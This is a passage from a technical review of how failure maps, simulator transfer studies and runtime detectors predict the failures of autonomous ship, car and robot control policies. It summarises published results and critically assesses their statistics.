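Lesy and colleagues attribute most of the failures to obstacles that appeared close to the ferry or directly ahead. The policy could only move the ferry forward and steer with the rear thruster, so the ferry often had no room to escape. A map with the obstacle's starting distance on one axis might therefore separate safe episodes from dangerous ones, but testing that would require another set of new ports.

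The ship experiments by Lee, Pham and Larsen and their colleagues also measured how well policies performed, but did not test a map's predictions on held-out encounters. The prediction tests described below used cars and robots, which move differently from ships and are not subject to COLREGs.

### New draws and new combinations

Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on new random draws in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*. They took 6,122 simulated roads on which a lane-keeping program had driven a car, and the car had left its lane on half of them. They fitted several prediction models to 80 percent of the roads and tested them on the other 20 percent. The table gives the results of the best model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

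| Information used | Share of warnings that were right | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the road | 91.1% | 86.9% |
| Behaviour of the car | 76.3% | 80.5% |
| Both | 95.8% | 91.5% |

Only the first row is a forecast, because the behaviour data include how much the steering varied over the whole run, which is known only after the run ends. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend the combined model for choosing tests without running them, but the model needs data that can only come from running the test.

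The first row is still encouraging, since a few facts about road shape were enough to predict most failures. But the car failed on half of the test roads, which makes warnings look far more reliable than they would be in normal driving. The false-alarm rate works out to 8.5 percent of the safe roads. If that rate stayed the same but the car failed on only 0.2 percent of roads, about 2 percent of warnings would be right. Ordinary roads might cause fewer false alarms, though, because the test roads came from programs designed to produce difficult ones.

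Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, tested predictions for combinations of conditions. Their program estimates a simulated car's collision rate as it drives. Beforehand, they measured how separate conditions, such as a blurred or blocked camera, changed the chance that the car would slow down for an obstacle. During the drive, monitoring software detects the current conditions and the program combines their effects. For two independent conditions $s_1$ and $s_2$, the rule is

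$$P(\text{success} \mid s_1, s_2) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s_1)\,P(\text{success} \mid s_2)}{P(\text{success})}.$$

Suppose a ship's policy succeeds in 99 percent of all encounters, 96 percent of those in strong wind and 95 percent of those with five ships nearby. For encounters with both conditions, the rule predicts a success rate of $0.96 \times 0.95 / 0.99 \approx 92$ percent. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that the two conditions don't interact. If strong wind made it impossible to complete the turns needed in heavy traffic, the rule would still predict 92 percent.

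Hartsell and colleagues compared their program's estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated runs in varied weather, some with camera faults. The baseline was a constant rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over those same runs. This made it demanding, since no other constant rate would have fitted the results better. The log likelihood, a measure of how probable the forecasts made the actual results, was −709.8 for the program and −740.7 for the baseline. Averaged over the runs, the program gave the observed number of collisions about 5 percent more probability than the baseline did.

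The improvement is modest, and the program predicted too many collisions whenever its estimate was above one per minute. The evaluation may not have been completely held out, since a few of the 46 generated scenes also supplied data for the estimates. Results from a car that collides nearly once a minute are also weak evidence about policies that rarely fail. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would seldom produce a failure in a more refined system.

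The method is close to a live heatmap. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a follow-up to *ReSonAte*, the program stores the probabilities in lookup tables and reads them during the drive.

### Beyond the tested range

Extending a map beyond its tested range can be badly misleading. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), success rates on three simulated robot tasks were lower in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. They fell from 89 to 57 percent for sorting, from 60 to 36 percent for stacking and from 40 to 29 percent for pushing an object into place. Applying the familiar rates to the unfamiliar conditions would have overestimated success by 11 to 32 percentage points. A surrogate model can show how uncertain its predictions are outside the tested range, but only new tests can reduce that uncertainty.

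Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict success in conditions where they had never run the robot. Their policies controlled a robot arm that picked up objects using camera images. The method starts with photographs from normal operation:

1. An image generator edits them to show a change, such as blue lighting or a person beside the table.
2. Software runs the edited images through the policy's network and measures how far the network's internal representation of each one lies from those of normal images.
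3. Images beyond a set distance count as anomalous. The limit is chosen so that the anomalous share of normal images equals the normal failure rate, about 35 percent.
4. The predicted success rate is 1 minus the anomalous share of the edited images. If 60 of 100 images are anomalous, the prediction is 40 percent.

They checked the predictions for two policies under 12 changes, with at least 20 real trials for each policy and change. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual success were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 means the method ranked all 12 changes correctly.

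Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the height would matter much more, which would have been hard to guess.

Majumdar and colleagues say the errors are roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials per condition. That is fair for the first policy but generous for the second. If the true success rate is 50 percent, an estimate from 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average, which is half the second policy's error. Their main results also lack a simple baseline, such as predicting the same success rate for all 12 changes, so it is hard to tell how much the method improves on a guess.

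The method can find only changes that appear in the image. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that is heavier than it looks. On a ship, a strong current or a full load of cargo could make a turn much harder while leaving the camera image almost unchanged.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video model to predict how robot policies will perform with new backgrounds, distracting items and unfamiliar objects. Predicted and real success rates were strongly correlated, especially for backgrounds and distracting items. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and were hard to tell apart. These results compare policies with one another, whereas a heatmap has to compare conditions for a single policy. The researchers also found some unsafe behaviour in the simulator and then reproduced it on real robots.

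### From one simulator to another

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of a coloured map in *Two is Better Than One*. They generated roads with the DeepHyperion search program and mapped the failures of lane-keeping networks in two general-purpose driving simulators. One pair of axes was the number of curves and the sharpest curvature, and the cells ranged from green for no failures to red for failure every time. They then reran the same roads in a third simulator, a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car.

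They tested two versions of each of three networks. One drove using ordinary simulator images, and the other used images that software had converted to look like photographs. The table shows how well each map's failure rates correlated with the digital twin's. The last column is for a combined map, in which each cell is the product of the failure rates in the first two simulators.

| Network and images | First simulator | Second simulator | Combined |
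|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

All the correlations are positive, so the maps predict failures in unseen encounters to some extent. The combined map came closest to the twin in four of the six cases, but in two of those its lead was 0.01 or less. Its main benefit is protection against unknowingly relying on the worse simulator.

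The networks that drove better had less predictable maps. Networks using photo-like images completed an average of 95 percent of the twin's test roads, compared with 69 percent for those using simulated images, but their combined maps had correlations of only 0.42 to 0.46. Six maps are too few to establish a rule. A plausible explanation is that the failures remaining in a good policy depend on finer details, which differ more between simulators.

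Multiplying the failure rates also damages calibration. If both simulators correctly give a failure rate of 30 percent, the combined map shows 9 percent. The map can also overestimate failure. In one cell, the network failed every time in both simulators but only half the time in the twin. A map like this can help testers decide which roads to try first, but an operator shouldn't read its numbers as probabilities.

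Biagiola and colleagues used the same roads in all three simulators, so they tested only the change of simulator. A ship leaving port would face new encounters and a real sea at the same time. Their comparison also did not include a real car, although earlier research had found that three networks steered similarly in the digital twin and in the car it copies.

### From simulation to the real vehicle

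*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) investigated simulated failures on a test track. In the scenario, a car turned right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The car ran the open-source Apollo driving software and had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, measured between their centres. It failed in 2 percent of 1,294 simulations. The researchers repeated seven of these simulations several times each on the track, using a real car and a dummy.

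| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 5 | 0 |

One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The simulation clearly helped find dangerous tests, but the rates are very uncertain with so few runs. The 95 percent intervals are 31 to 86 percent for the cases predicted to be unsafe and 1 to 30 percent for the 15 runs predicted to be safe. Repeats of the same case may also resemble each other, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

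The simulated distances matched the track runs less well than the simulated verdicts did. In one case the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in a track run. In another, repeated track runs gave distances from about 3 to 14 metres, a spread that a single simulated margin can't represent.

Track tests are also slow. Setting up the scenario took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. At that pace, 100 runs in each of 400 cells would take 1,600 half-days. Testers have time to check only a few cells on a real vehicle, and they should include some green ones, because checking only red cells can't reveal the failures that the simulator missed.

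*DREAM* (2026) compares three robot policies on two tasks, in the real world and in a digital reconstruction. The simulation ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, although a high correlation is easy to get with only three points. Its success rates were less accurate, and in five of the six comparisons they were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. An operator could rely on the ranking to choose between policies, but would need to correct the success rates before using them to decide whether to take over.

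Testers can make such a correction by adjusting the simulator to match real results. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) does this for an indoor navigation robot. The researchers ran the robot in a real space and a simulated copy of it, measured the correlation between the results, and looked for simulator settings that maximized it. Testers who tune a simulator this way need new real runs to test it, because they have already used the first set for tuning.

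Testers can check some failures more easily with recorded data. A network may miss an obstacle in simulation only because the artificial image is unrealistic. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches real, labelled recordings for moments that match a simulated failure, so that testers can see whether the network fails on the real data too. For ships, this could confirm that a camera system overlooks small boats in rain. The method works less well for steering errors, because the other vessels in a recording can't react to a new manoeuvre.

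In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to steer through congested coastal water, then installed it without further training on a real 17-ton uncrewed vessel. The vessel travelled at 10 knots, with an operator aboard who could take control. In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 93 percent of runs along a coast and 90 percent of runs into a port. These percentages are consistent with 30 runs each, which would give intervals of 79 to 98 percent and 74 to 97 percent.

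The vessel completed both routes smoothly and without a collision. The coastline and fixed obstacles existed only in the software, though the software also accounted for real vessels nearby using their AIS signals. The trials therefore tested control of a real hull more than detection of real hazards. Cui and colleagues show the tracks but give no failure rate for the sea trials, so the results can't be compared with the 93 and 90 percent from simulation.

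Two altered versions of the policy did worse than the full policy at sea. Cui and colleagues had trained one without random currents and disturbances, and its track wavered. The other, which had no memory of earlier observations, steered erratically and collided. The version without memory had also done worse than the full policy in simulation, so the simulation correctly predicted that it would be weaker. A simulator without disturbances might not have revealed the other version's wavering.

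### Detectors that judge each situation as it occurs

A runtime detector uses the sensor readings themselves instead of the few named conditions in a map. *Fare* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) builds a detector into navigation networks for a walking robot. During training, the network learns to compress familiar camera images into a standard range of internal values. The detector then flags an image as unfamiliar if its values fall far outside that range. It also produces its own heatmap, which marks the part of the image that caused the warning and helps the robot decide which way to turn.

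In real trials with two networks, the detector recognised a blacked-out camera, a blocked path and an unreachable goal in all 10 trials of each, and an obstacle suddenly appearing nearby in 9 of 10. The robot then responded properly in 70 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the network and the type of failure. Because Wang and colleagues caused a failure in every trial, the detection rates don't show how often the detector would give a false alarm on an ordinary trip.

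The warnings also came late by maritime standards. In the recorded test set, each failure began eight seconds into a ten-second recording, and any detection from then on counted. A walking robot can stop almost at once, but a ship's operator may need a warning eight minutes before the closest approach, when the camera image may still look normal. A map can provide a warning that early if the forecast conditions fall in a red cell.

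Unfamiliar situations are not always dangerous, and familiar ones are not always safe. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, therefore train a predictor on examples of the policy succeeding and failing. It examines the recent sensor readings and predicts whether the policy is about to fail. After training in $N$ environments, the predictor's average error in new ones is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than its training error plus

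$$\sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $D$ measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. With $N = 10{,}000$, $D = 5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this adds 2.7 percentage points. For a policy that fails in 0.2 percent of encounters, such a guarantee is worthless, because a predictor that never gave a warning would be wrong only 0.2 percent of the time. Farid and colleagues recognise that total error can be a poor measure and also derive separate limits for missed failures and false alarms. In their experiments with a drone and a robot arm, the guaranteed limits were close to the observed error rates.

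The guarantee covers only new environments from the same source as the training ones, which here means new random draws on a map. It does not cover a different sea area, a new sensor or the move from simulation to a real ship.

Maps and detectors of unfamiliar inputs should miss different things. The table sets out what their designs imply for five situations at sea.

| Situation | Map | Detector of unfamiliar inputs |
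|---|---|---|
| Fast ferry of a kind the policy often hit in tests | Red if speed is an axis | No warning if ferries were common in training |
| Tug towing a barge on a long line, absent from the tests | Possibly green | Probably a warning |
| Camera goes black | No warning unless camera faults are an axis | Warning |
| False satellite signal that gradually shifts the position | Wrong cell | Probably no warning |
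| Oddly shaped but harmless vessel | Green | Possible false alarm |

Using both could therefore help, but the result depends on how they are combined. Suppose a detector flags 300 of the 10,000 invented encounters, including 12 of the 20 failures. Two possible rules for combining them are below, assuming the detector's errors are independent of the map's.

| Rule | Failures found | Warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
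|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 16 of 20 | 500 | 3.2% |
| Detector alone | 12 of 20 | 300 | 4.0% |
| Warn if either does | About 18 of 20 | About 776 | 2.4% |
| Warn only if both do | About 10 of 20 | About 24 | 41% |

A sensible display might show a silent mark when only one of them gives a warning and sound an alarm when both do. But their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both rely on the same sensors.

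*ReSonAte* tests such a combination. Its stored probabilities serve as the map, and one of its monitors detects unfamiliar camera images. Together they predicted collisions better than the constant collision rate did, but Hartsell and colleagues did not report separate results for the probabilities and the monitors, so the contribution of each is unknown. The monitors lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, while calculating the risk took 0.3 milliseconds. Even the longer cycle would be fast enough for a ship, whose policy may choose a new heading only once a second.
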